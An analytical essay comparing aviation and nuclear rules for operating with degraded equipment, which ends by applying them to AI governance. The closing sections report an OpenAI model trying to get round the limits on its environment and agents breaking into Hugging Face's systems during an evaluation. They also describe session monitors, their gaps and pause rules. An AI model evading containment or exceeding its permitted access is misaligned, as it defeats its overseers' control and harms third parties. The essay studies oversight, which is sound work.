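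### Operability determinations

A reactor's staff face a similar problem when they find a cracked pipe support or a bearing that runs hot. The equipment still works, but it might not work in an accident. The staff must decide whether it still counts as operable, a decision called an operability determination. The NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a chapter of its inspection manual, describes how inspectors should review that decision.

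A licensed senior reactor operator on the shift makes the decision. Engineers may prepare the analysis, but that operator has to approve it. The operator presumes that equipment declared operable stays operable until there is evidence otherwise, and periodic tests support this presumption.

1. Someone finds a condition, such as an unusual reading, and the operator considers whether it has more than a trivial effect on the equipment's safety function.
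2. If the equipment has clearly failed, for example because it has lost power or failed a required test, the operator declares it inoperable and no determination is necessary.
3. If the effect is not trivial but the equipment may still work, the presumption no longer holds. The plant then needs some other basis for relying on the equipment, such as a test, an analysis, operating experience or engineering judgement.
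4. The operator decides whether there is reasonable assurance that the equipment can do its job. If there is not, the operator declares it inoperable and follows the technical specifications.

The analysis has to assume that the accident happens, so a plant cannot keep relying on a doubtful pump by arguing that the pump will probably never be needed. The plant should also consider whether similar equipment has the same condition, as with the diesel generators described earlier.

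This procedure has an advantage over a list of items because the operator has to consider what the equipment does in an accident and whether the condition threatens that function. Applied to the heater in Madrid, it would have directed attention to the relay, but only if somebody had recognised the relay as part of the problem.

### While the answer is uncertain

The NRC allows no state between operable and inoperable, so a plant cannot label a pump "under evaluation" and treat it as neither. The plant relies on the pump fully until the operator judges it inoperable, and the Completion Time starts at that point.

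The NRC sets no fixed time limit for the decision. It expects the operator to assess the condition "without undue delay" using the information available, then to collect any other information that could change the answer and decide promptly. If new information contradicts an earlier decision, the operator should declare the equipment inoperable. In 2019 the NRC removed the chapter's separate headings for "immediate" and "prompt" determinations (*Change Notice 19-032*).

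Operation therefore tends to continue when there is doubt. Under the NRC's guidance, a question or concern is not enough by itself to overturn the presumption of operability, and an inspector who disagrees with the operator should bring credible technical evidence that is new or different. In the guidance's example, a diesel generator's bearing runs hot during a test and the operator decides that the generator is still operable. An inspector might respond with an unnoticed rising temperature trend, or a manufacturer's limit lower than the alarm setting.

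The rule prevents a plant from shutting down over every worry, which would carry its own risk. But it also lets a broken component stay in service, with no deadline, while engineers look for evidence that it is broken. The NRC reduces this danger by requiring a high degree of confidence and by asking for enough documentation that another specialist could follow the reasoning.

A plant may also use compensatory measures, such as extra monitoring, to keep doubtful equipment operable or to restore its operability. The NRC wants these measures to be simple and to add little work for the operators. It also warns against repeating a failed test until the equipment passes, without finding the cause. An intermittent fault can easily disappear on the second attempt, so a pass would prove very little.

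If a required test disables a system, the operators must declare it inoperable during the test, and afterwards they should verify that whatever they altered works again. Ouellet's self-test in Montreal had no such check. If he had afterwards compared the gauges with how they were before he touched the breaker, he would have seen that he had made things worse.

### Safeguards after Gimli

The Board of Inquiry's *Recommendations With Respect to Aviation Safety* (1985) lists the changes Air Canada made before the inquiry finished and the further changes Lockwood wanted.

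- **Fuel checks.** Pilots and mechanics now had to read the measuring devices and work out the fuel weight independently, then compare results. New charts converted depth straight to kilograms, which removed the step that had gone wrong.
- **Fault records.** The airline introduced a separate log for aircraft defects, with numbered and coloured pages, so that staff could find outstanding faults more easily.
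- **Labels and breakers.** Lockwood recommended better labels for inoperative equipment and hard collars that prevent anyone from easily pushing in a deactivated breaker.
- **Status of the list.** He wanted the airline to tell all pilots and maintenance staff that the list on board was binding and that nobody could use the master list to get around it. The airline had made a video on the subject, but only for pilots, and he knew of one case in which staff had disregarded the list even after the accident.

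A hard collar would probably have been the most effective of these on the day, because it works even if nobody understands the fault. Ouellet would have had to remove it deliberately, and the missing collar would have warned others. The new log's usefulness depends on what people write in it. Lockwood thought that the mistaken assumptions might never have arisen if Yaremko had added that the gauges were working again.

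These measures did not fix the fault. The airline's processor had already caused trouble on 5 and 14 July, but the mechanics who met the aircraft at the gate did not have its history. Between October 1984 and early March 1985, Air Canada's two newest 767s had 48 recorded faults in their fuel systems, including about 20 cases of blank gauges, each of which gave someone another chance to pick the wrong entry.

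In response to the Spanair accident, EASA required crews of that family of aircraft to test the take-off warning before every flight. The test can reveal that the warning is silent without anyone having to connect the fault to a hot probe, but it cannot detect a fault that develops afterwards.

### How often people choose wrongly

Accident reports describe individual errors in detail but give little idea of how common they are. In *Aircraft Minimum Equipment List*, Obadimu, Karanikas and Kourousis reviewed safety investigation reports of events involving these lists. The largest group, at 50%, was aircraft that had departed against the list's requirements. The researchers also criticise the methods manufacturers use to analyse failures, such as fault trees, for leaving out the interaction between people and machines.

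The 50% is a share of investigated events, so it doesn't mean that half of all deferrals break the rules, or even that this is the most common mistake. A departure with a prohibited fault is easy to recognise afterwards by comparing the log with the list, but a deferral like the one in Madrid, where the entry seemed to fit, would normally go unnoticed unless an accident followed.

Voluntary reports have a different bias. In about 2003, Munro and Kanki, researchers at NASA, studied errors with minimum equipment lists using the agency's confidential system for American pilots and mechanics to report their own mistakes. Such reports can show how people misread an entry or forget a procedure, often in their own words. But people can report only the mistakes they notice, and some choose not to report them, so the reports cannot give an error rate. To calculate one, an airline would need to randomly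 sample its deferrals, including those that caused no trouble, and have a second mechanic diagnose each fault independently.

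## Making operators keep to the limits

Breaking one of these rules usually does no harm, so accidents reveal only a few of the violations. To find the rest, the FAA and the NRC rely on companies to record and report their own violations, and send inspectors to check.

### Permission to use the list

An airline needs the FAA's authorisation before it can use an MEL. It first consults its principal inspectors, the FAA staff who oversee it, then submits the draft list, the manuals the list refers to and the related parts of its training. The inspectors review the list, then the airline's MEL management programme. If they are satisfied, they issue authorisation D095.

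The management programme is meant to keep people from forgetting deferred repairs. It must record when each deferral began and when mechanics made the repair, assign duties by job title, and plan for the necessary parts, staff and facilities. If a repair is late, a supervisor must find out why and when mechanics expect to finish it.

The supervisor must also review how many deferred items each aircraft has. The repair categories do not limit that number, so an airline could meet every repair deadline and still let one aircraft accumulate a dozen faults.

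### Extensions and penalties

If a part does not arrive in time, the airline may extend a category B or C limit once on its own authority. It should notify its FAA office within 24 hours of doing so. The extension can't be longer than the original interval, so three days can become six and ten can become twenty. In the earlier example of a category B fault recorded at one o'clock on Monday morning, the deadline would move from the end of Thursday to the end of Sunday, 167 hours after the pilot recorded the fault.

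The airline must ask the FAA for any further extension, and for any extension to a category A or D limit. The FAA may also withdraw an airline's right to approve its own extensions if the airline is clearly abusing it. The guidance does not specify how many extensions amount to abuse, but inspectors can use the 24-hour notices to spot a pattern. Losing this right most hurts airlines that depend on extensions, and the FAA can withdraw it without proving that any single extension was unsafe.

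The FAA can also seek civil penalties. In August 2008 it proposed $7.1 million against American Airlines, partly over two MD-83s with faults in their automatic flight systems. According to the FAA, the airline had deferred the repairs under the wrong provisions of its MEL, and the aircraft made 58 flights in violation of the rules. One of the aircraft kept flying after an FAA inspector pointed out the mistake. Each flight can count as a separate violation, so the penalties for one wrong deferral can add up within days.

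### The French ramp checks

An aircraft that satisfies its own regulator may still fail an inspection abroad. Inspectors doing ramp checks in France found American aircraft whose operators were deferring repairs directly under the manufacturer's master list. The FAA allowed this for private operators, mostly of business jets, that held a letter of authorisation. EASA wanted each aircraft to have its own approved MEL, according to *FAA Weighs MEL LOA Policy for International Ops*, a report by the aviation news outlet AIN.

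The Flight Service Bureau, which advises operators on international flights, believed that the FAA and EASA had tentatively agreed that American operators flying abroad would obtain a more extensive authorisation, D195, and that EASA would give them time to do so. The FAA then began to reconsider because of the work involved, and in August 2018 it had still not decided. It was considering keeping the simpler authorisation, also numbered D095 for private operators, with closer checks on the equipment.

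EASA had a reasonable safety argument, since manufacturers do not write a master list for any one operator. The FAA had to weigh this against the work of reviewing a separate list for every small operator. While the agencies disagreed, an operator could follow American policy exactly and still fail a check in Paris.

### How the NRC finds out

The surveillance requirements are the first check on a reactor's equipment. The standard specifications let operators extend most test intervals by 25%, so a 31-day interval can last almost 39 days. If operators discover that they have missed a test, they generally have at least 24 hours to perform it before they must treat the equipment as inoperable.

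Licensees must also report certain events to the NRC. Under federal regulations, 10 CFR 50.72 sets deadlines for telephone reports, and 10 CFR 50.73 requires written reports. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, publishes these rules as *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* and *Licensee event report system*. The deadlines in July 2026 were as follows.

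| Event | Report |
|---|---|
| Emergency departure from the technical specifications | By telephone within 1 hour |
| Start of a shutdown that the specifications require | By telephone within 4 hours |
| Serious degradation of the plant, or an event that could have prevented a safety function | By telephone within 8 hours |
| Completion of a required shutdown, or operation that the specifications prohibited | In writing within 60 days of discovery |

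A written report must describe the event's cause, the plant's condition at the time, any human errors and similar events at the same plant. If a failure made a safety train inoperable, the licensee must estimate how long the train was out of service after the failure was discovered.

A licensee need not report a late test if it then performs the test and finds that the equipment could have done its job. It also need not report one component's failure as the loss of a safety function if redundant equipment in the same system was available. A plant that loses one cooling train and repairs it within 72 hours therefore normally reports nothing, however often this happens.

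The NRC needs people on site to see that kind of pattern, and it stations two resident inspectors at each operating plant. They can read the control room logs, look at the equipment and ask why the same pump keeps failing. However, many plants have two or more reactors, and the inspectors examine only a sample of the work.

### What a violation costs

Breaking the technical specifications violates the licence. The NRC may simply record a minor violation, but it takes escalated enforcement action on more serious ones. It took 73 such actions in 2024 across all its work, which also covers hospitals and other users of radioactive material, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report*. It proposed fines in 14 of them, totalling $188,000. In 2025 it proposed 12 fines totalling $203,400, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline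 in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

The average fine in 2025 was therefore $16,950. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour earns $40,000 an hour, so the average fine equals about 25 minutes of revenue. Fines for reactor licensees can be much larger than the average, but for most violations the fine will matter less to the company than extra inspections, bad publicity or an order to shut down.

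The NRC issued notices of violation without a fine in 79% of the 2025 cases. It considers this high share a good result because it indicates that most licensees find and correct violations themselves. That interpretation is fair if inspectors would have found the violations that licensees did not report, but we can't check this from the enforcement totals, which include only violations that somebody found.

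### Notices of enforcement discretion

If a reactor is about to exceed a Completion Time and the repair needs only a few more hours, the licensee can ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion (NOED), in which the agency agrees not to enforce a particular limit for a stated period. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion*, part of its enforcement manual, restricts these notices to temporary noncompliance that the licensee did not anticipate. The licensee must justify the request on safety grounds and usually proposes compensating restrictions. The NRC may still penalise the licensee for whatever caused the problem, such as poor maintenance.

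The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists the notices from 2000 to early December 2025. The totals below include two refusals and one extension of an earlier notice, but leave out a group of entries from 2002 that name individuals instead of reactors.

| Years | Entries | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 61 | 15 |
| 2004–2010 | 19 | 3 |
| 2011–2014 | 28 | 7 |
| 2015–2019 | 8 | 2 |
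| 2020–2025 | 16 | 3 |

The peak was 20 in 2003. The numbers vary with circumstances as well as with policy. All six entries for 2012 are dated July or August, and at least one, for the Braidwood plant in Illinois, came about because hot weather had warmed the cooling pond above the limit in the specifications, a problem that repairs could not have fixed.

Notices are rare compared with the ordinary use of Completion Times. TSTF estimates that American plants entered the condition for an inoperable diesel generator about 2,800 times a year between 2005 and 2010. In those six years the NRC issued 17 notices in total, across all types of equipment.

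The two refusals do not show how strict the NRC is, because a licensee that expects a refusal can shut down its plant without asking, or withdraw its request after a discouraging phone call. But a licensee that makes a formal request has good reason to expect approval.

In 1994 the NRC found that its staff were applying the policy inconsistently, and both a staff team and the agency's Inspector General investigated. According to the NRC's *Issue 180*, the investigations found that the staff had generally followed procedures and adequately considered public safety. The NRC kept the policy and revised its instructions in November 1995.

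### Departing from the licence in an emergency

Operators in an emergency may have no time to ask permission. Since 1983, 10 CFR 50.54(x) has allowed them to take reasonable action that departs from the licence or the technical specifications when the action is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and there is no obvious way to provide equivalent protection within the rules. The NRC's 1982 proposal, *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency*, presented the change as a clarification of what licensees may do.

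A licensed senior operator must approve the departure, or someone higher in the company if one is available. The NRC's draft notice *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explained that the more senior person does not need an operator's licence or the agreement of someone who has one. The industry's model security plan had called for approval from both the senior operator and the more senior person, and the NRC said each company could decide whether to require this. Requiring both approvals would guard against a manager who misunderstands the plant, but it could delay an urgent action.

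The one-hour telephone report and the written report make it hard to use this exception without being noticed. American rules similarly allow a captain to deviate from them as far as an in-flight emergency requires. Neither provision would have covered the departure from Montreal with blank gauges, since nothing forced that aircraft to leave.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. These pumps supply the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. Three auxiliary feedwater pumps started automatically, but a closed valve in each of the two supply lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. The plant's technical specifications did not permit it to operate with the whole auxiliary feedwater system blocked. An operator found the closed valves about eight minutes into the accident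 and opened them.

Staff had closed the valves for a routine test two days earlier. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny could not determine whether staff had failed to reopen them or someone had closed them again. A maintenance tag covered one of the indicator lights that would have shown that the valves were closed. NRC investigators also found that the test procedure required staff to close both valves at once, so they violated the specifications each time they followed it.

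Nobody knew about the fault, so nobody had decided to break the limit, and the time allowed for restoring the system had not started. The test meant to confirm that the pumps would work had probably disabled the system, but the paperwork recorded the test as successful.

The commission concluded that the eight-minute delay did not significantly affect the outcome. The core melted mainly because a relief valve stuck open and the operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling. The closed valves added to the confusion, but they are better evidence that a plant can be in breach without its operators knowing than of the harm such a breach can do. After the accident the NRC extended its new resident inspector programme to all operating plants. An inspector walking past the control panel might have noticed the closed valves, though the plant's own operators had missed them through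 several shifts.

### Chernobyl

The operators of Unit 4 at Chernobyl had to maintain a minimum operating reactivity margin, which measured control rod insertion as an equivalent number of fully inserted rods. If the margin fell below 15, they had to shut the reactor down immediately. According to calculations made after the accident, the margin was about eight shortly before the test that ended in the explosion of 26 April 1986.

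INSAG-7, a 1992 report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains why the limit failed. No automatic system shut the reactor down when the margin fell too low, so the limit depended entirely on the operators. A computer calculated the margin, but the operators had no convenient, continuous reading of it. Their instructions presented the margin mainly as a way to control how power was distributed in the core.

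The limit had another purpose, which nobody had explained to them. Each control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod began to enter the core, the graphite displaced water from the bottom of its channel and briefly increased the reaction there. With very few rods inserted, an emergency shutdown could therefore raise the power before reducing it. A test at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed this effect in 1983, but the designers had neither corrected it nor made sure operators understood it.

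The group's first report, in 1986, mostly blamed violations by the operators. INSAG-7 gave much more weight to the design and found that some of the supposed violations had not broken any rule in force. The operators did break the rule on the reactivity margin, but stricter supervision would have done little to prevent this, because they could not easily see the margin and did not know the purpose of the limit.

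### Davis-Besse

In August 2001, after inspectors had found cracks around the nozzles in the lids of several reactor vessels, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order that would have forced an earlier shutdown, but the agency and the company agreed to a shutdown on 16 February, 47 days after the end-of-year date.

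In early March, workers found a cavity about the size of a football in the vessel lid. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick was holding back the coolant.

The plant's specifications allowed no leakage through the coolant pressure boundary. The filters on the containment air monitors, which help to detect leaks, kept clogging with rust and boric acid, a sign of a leak. Staff went from changing the filters about once a month to changing them every other day. This kept the monitors working, as the specifications required, but nobody investigated why the filters were clogging. The mistake was similar to the one made with the Spanair heater.

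The NRC's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that a desire to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced the decision. The agency's chairman disagreed. The company had also given the NRC inaccurate information about its earlier inspections, which weakened the basis for the agency's decision. In 2005 the NRC proposed its largest fine ever, $5.45 million, which is less than six days of the plant's revenue at the rate assumed above.

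The cavity had taken years to form, so a December inspection would probably have found nearly as much damage. The extra 47 days mattered because the plant ran longer with a weakened vessel. The risk estimates used in the decision covered cracked nozzles but not a hole in the lid.

### Whether discretion weakens the limits

If a company can negotiate a deadline, its managers may plan around the extension they expect. Captain Pearson believed, partly because of earlier exceptions, that the maintenance centre could authorise what the MEL forbade. Davis-Besse is evidence that a regulator can make the same kind of exception when a shutdown would be expensive and the danger is uncertain.

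A rigid shutdown can be more dangerous than a short delay. American law accepts this for fuel reprocessing plants. If a plant exceeds a safety limit, the regulation in the eCFR requires corrective action or a shutdown, unless shutting down "would further reduce the margin of safety".

Critics of the NRC do not necessarily object to NOEDs. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a set of slides from EFMR, a Pennsylvania group that monitors nuclear plants, accuses the agency of tolerating violations without any structured analysis, but treats NOEDs as the exception. The slides also describe how Duke Energy asked for two more years to meet a fire protection standard, and the NRC refused after analysing the risk.

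In a typical NOED, the operators know what is broken, ask for a fixed number of hours or days, and add restrictions for that time. The Davis-Besse decision was not an NOED, and the company was asking to postpone finding out what was wrong. Engineers can estimate the risk of running longer with a known fault, but they have to guess at the risk of delaying an inspection. Regulators should be much less willing to let a company delay an inspection than to give it more time to fix a known fault, even when the calculated risk looks similar.

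The record of notices suggests that discretion has not replaced the fixed limits, since plants use it a few times a year among thousands of entries into LCO conditions. Judging whether the decisions were good is harder, because it would require comparing the risk the NRC accepted with the risk of the shutdowns it avoided, case by case, including the requests that plants withdrew.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

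In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gives 23 November 2026 as the deadline. So far the changes affect inspection more than the limits themselves.

In March 2026 the NRC announced changes that it expected to cut the hours spent on baseline inspections, the routine inspections that every plant receives, by 38%. The Commission kept eight of the resident inspectors' procedures and dropped five, moving the most important parts of those five into other procedures, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). An annual engineering team inspection will now take place every three years. Resident inspectors will also take over some work from regional specialists, after extra training.

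The NRC argues that the dropped inspection procedures identified few problems and that plants have performed well. But inspectors may have found little either because there was little to find or because licensees are careful when they expect an inspection. Dropping the procedures is riskier if the second explanation is right, and no one can tell from the number of findings which one is.

Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a rule proposed in July 2026 that would let licensees use risk calculations to justify more plant changes without prior approval. Licensees still need a licence amendment to change an LCO. The proposal matters more for the requirements that the NRC moved out of the specifications after 1995, because it would loosen the regulation that governs changes to them. The NRC hoped to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early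 in 2027.

Some changes have little bearing on enforcement. The new hearing procedures set faster schedules for amendments that adopt TSTF's model specifications, but not for enforcement cases, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. Part 53, a new licensing framework for commercial reactors, keeps a duty to notify the NRC immediately of certain events and, like the older rules, allows departures from the specifications in a national security emergency.

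The agency's ability to enforce its rules also depends on its staff. When a plant requests a notice of enforcement discretion, staff must judge, often within hours, whether its argument for staying at power is sound. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports unusually high attrition at the NRC and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced people and replacing them with interns and fellows.

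Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argue that the reforms also reduce the regulator's independence. They attribute some of the pressure to AI companies that want nuclear power for their data centres. The NRC agreed to the delay at Davis-Besse when its formal independence was not in question, so a regulator under more political pressure to keep reactors running may find it even harder to refuse one.

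## What is already fixed in advance for AI systems

An entry in an MEL or a reactor's action table describes a degraded state before it occurs, limits how long that state may last, restricts what the operator may do in the meantime, and has the agreement of someone outside the company. Several sets of rules for AI systems have some of these four features, and AI companies improvised others during 2026.

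| Rule or measure | Described in advance | Time limit | Restrictions | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US change plans for AI medical devices | Yes, for planned updates | No | Tests each update must pass | Yes |
| EU AI Act, changes declared before sale | Yes, for planned changes | No | Set by the provider | Sometimes |
| EU AI Act, backup or fail-safe plans | Left to the provider | No | Left to the provider | Sometimes |
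| UN rules for automated lane keeping | Yes | Seconds | Slow down, warn others, stop | Yes |
| Restricted driving after a sensor fault (research) | Yes | No | Lower speed, fewer roads | No |
| OpenAI's restored access to a long-running model, July 2026 | No | None stated | Limited access, added monitoring | None stated |
| OpenAI's alert rule, August 2026 | Yes | 30 minutes | None until staff pause the activity | None reported |
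| OpenAI's training without internet, October 2026 | No | None stated | No live internet | None reported |
| Failure of OpenAI's Control Room, November 2026 | Yes | Immediate stop | No model output | None reported |

### Planned updates to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a well-developed scheme for approving changes to an AI system in advance. A manufacturer that retrains its software after FDA authorisation may have to apply again. To avoid this, it can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its original application, and the FDA then reviews the planned changes together with the device.

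FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new application.

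An early example is Caption Guidance, software that guides a user through an ultrasound scan of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and noted in its 2021 action plan for AI software that the manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to cover later modifications.

An authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP) makes a later version of the software part of what the regulator has already accepted, as an approved minimum equipment list (MEL) does for an aircraft with a listed fault. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard caution that guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities, but the plans have a basis in a law that Congress passed in December 2022. That law also lets the FDA require a manufacturer to notify the agency if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

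A manufacturer chooses when to update its software and can spend weeks testing the change, whereas a fault happens without warning. Suppose a hospital uses software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and the manufacturer's update plan allows retraining on images from a new scanner if the software still finds 90% of bleeds in a test set. One night the archive that supplies each patient's earlier scans goes down. The software still runs, but less accurately, and the update plan doesn't cover this situation.

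Before selling the software, the manufacturer could have used the same method to test it without earlier scans, then asked the FDA to accept the result. A minimum equipment list entry might then let the software run for three days without the archive if a radiologist reads every scan within the hour. PCCPs are evidence that a regulator will approve a version of an AI system that doesn't exist yet if the manufacturer commits to a test in advance. Approving such a version is harder than approving one with a part missing, because the manufacturer can already build and measure the latter.

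### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of regulated products. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and another after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after sale doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified the change at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

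The Act's general definition may extend further, since it limits substantial modifications to changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. If the assessment covered running for two days without a particular filter, the provider could argue that this is a planned state. It is unclear whether losing a component counts as a "change" in this sense, and the provider would still need to show that the system met the Act's requirements without the filter.

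Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The article doesn't require redundancy, and it sets no minimum for what must still work and no limit on how long a backup may replace the original system. A provider could comply with a plan as detailed as a reactor's action table or with a paragraph about switching to manual processing.

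Whether an AI system needs outside approval depends on the product. Providers themselves assess most of the stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list. An independent body examines some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need independent certification, such as many medical devices.

Companies also have longer to prepare than the original Act gave them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

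### Vehicles that stop, and vehicles that carry on with less

Automated driving has the most precise rules for what a machine should do when it can't continue. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without continuous input from the driver. When the system reaches its limits or detects a fault, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver hasn't taken over after ten seconds, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing gently to a stop with its hazard lights on. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre can begin immediately. Once the manoeuvre is over, the system stays off until the driver restarts the engine.

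Engineers call the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre the minimal risk condition. It serves the same purpose as hot or cold shutdown in a reactor's specifications, and the manufacturer must demonstrate it to the authority that approves the vehicle type. This state is not always very safe, since a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. "Minimal" means that the risk is the lowest available once the trip can't continue.

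The regulation also covers partial loss of sensing. A manufacturer must show how the system detects conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and how it responds, for example by reducing speed.

In 2018, Colwell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo took this further by proposing software that tracks which capabilities a vehicle still has after a fault and shrinks its operational design domain to match. That domain is the set of roads, speeds and weather for which the vehicle's designers have judged it safe. The vehicle may keep driving within the smaller "restricted operational domain". The researchers also built a version of the software to test whether the design was workable.

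A simplified calculation shows how such a restriction could follow from a fault. Suppose a car reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. To stop within the distance its sensors cover, its speed v must satisfy:

0.5v + v²/8 ≤ sensor range in metres

With a sensor range of 100 metres, the highest speed is about 95 km/h. If the long-range sensor fails and the remaining sensors reach only 40 metres, the limit falls to about 58 km/h. The car could leave the motorway at that speed instead of stopping on it.

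This is more flexible than an MEL, because a formula adjusts the restriction to whatever range remains. But it has the weakness that the mechanics met in Madrid. The formula gives the right restriction only if the figure for remaining range is accurate, and a dirty or misaligned sensor may still appear to be working. A restricted domain also has no time limit of its own. A vehicle that loses a sensor mid-journey has good reason to finish the trip slowly, but that doesn't justify starting another the next morning.

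In a 2022 taxonomy for automotive systems, Stolte and colleagues made the vocabulary more exact. "Fail-operational" designs keep their normal performance after a fault, "fail-degraded" designs keep the function at reduced performance, and "fail-safe" designs go to a safe state. An MEL entry with no restrictions treats an aircraft as fail-operational with respect to that item, and one with an altitude limit treats it as fail-degraded.

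### What frontier developers had written down

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models had published safety frameworks before the events of 2026. These frameworks mostly base their requirements on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the policies it examined set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate.

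A capability threshold works like an LCO without its action table. It requires strong safeguards for a certain kind of model, but doesn't specify whether the model may keep serving users for four hours while its monitoring service is down.

The decisions also stay inside the company. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes comparable arrangements at Google DeepMind, where internal councils review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, and at Anthropic, which refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

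New laws require some public explanation of these practices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get round human oversight. When it published the framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said the document explained how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice.

### Restoring access to a long-running model

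*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew a model and brought it back with restrictions. Some staff had been using the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods. The company paused access because the model sometimes tried to get round the limits on its environment, which OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed.

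It then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that examines each session as a whole, because steps that look acceptable individually can together lead to a result the user would have forbidden. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue after confirming that the alarm was false.

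OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of earlier cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This evidence is useful but limited, because the safeguards' designers already knew about these kinds of failure and OpenAI rated the severity of the misses itself. It also warned that a replay doesn't always reproduce the same behaviour. After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

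Of the four features, the restored state had real restrictions and little else. Nobody had described the state before the pause, and OpenAI mentioned no review date or outside approval. The company could also loosen the restrictions on its own. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative and had since been tuning them to interrupt less often. An airline can also revise its MEL, but the MEL can never be less restrictive than the master list, and OpenAI described no equivalent limit.

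The person who wants the task finished decides whether to resume a paused session. The third time a monitor stops a session would be a natural point to require someone else's agreement before resuming, much as an airline must ask the FAA for a second extension.

### The August pauses and a 30-minute rule

The next pause was larger, and it came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation in July. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the latest models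 it meant to release.

OpenAI restored a more limited and secure way of executing code, assessed jobs individually before letting them resume, and gave safety research priority in moving to the more secure environments. Many jobs stayed paused until engineers had upgraded the environments they ran in. Anthropic took similar steps that month, reporting in a post of 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

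One of OpenAI's new rules closely resembles a Completion Time. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it goes to safety, security and research staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Under OpenAI's rule, staff who are still unsure when the time runs out should stop, which reverses the presumption of operability that reactor staff apply. The stricter default suits AI systems because pausing a training job, unlike shutting down a reactor, doesn't put a plant through a transient, and a capable agent may be making matters worse while people deliberate.

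Thirty minutes may still be too long. If the company used the full time at both stages, an hour would pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, and an agent acting every ten seconds would take 360 actions. No published calculation connects the limit to the damage a model could do in that time. The limit seems to be based on judgement, as most of the standard Completion Times were.

Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimated that the system added 20% to the computing power needed for the models it monitored. An operator short of capacity would therefore have a reason to switch it off for a day. An MEL has to withstand the same kind of pressure when an aircraft is at the gate with broken equipment.

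### Training without the internet

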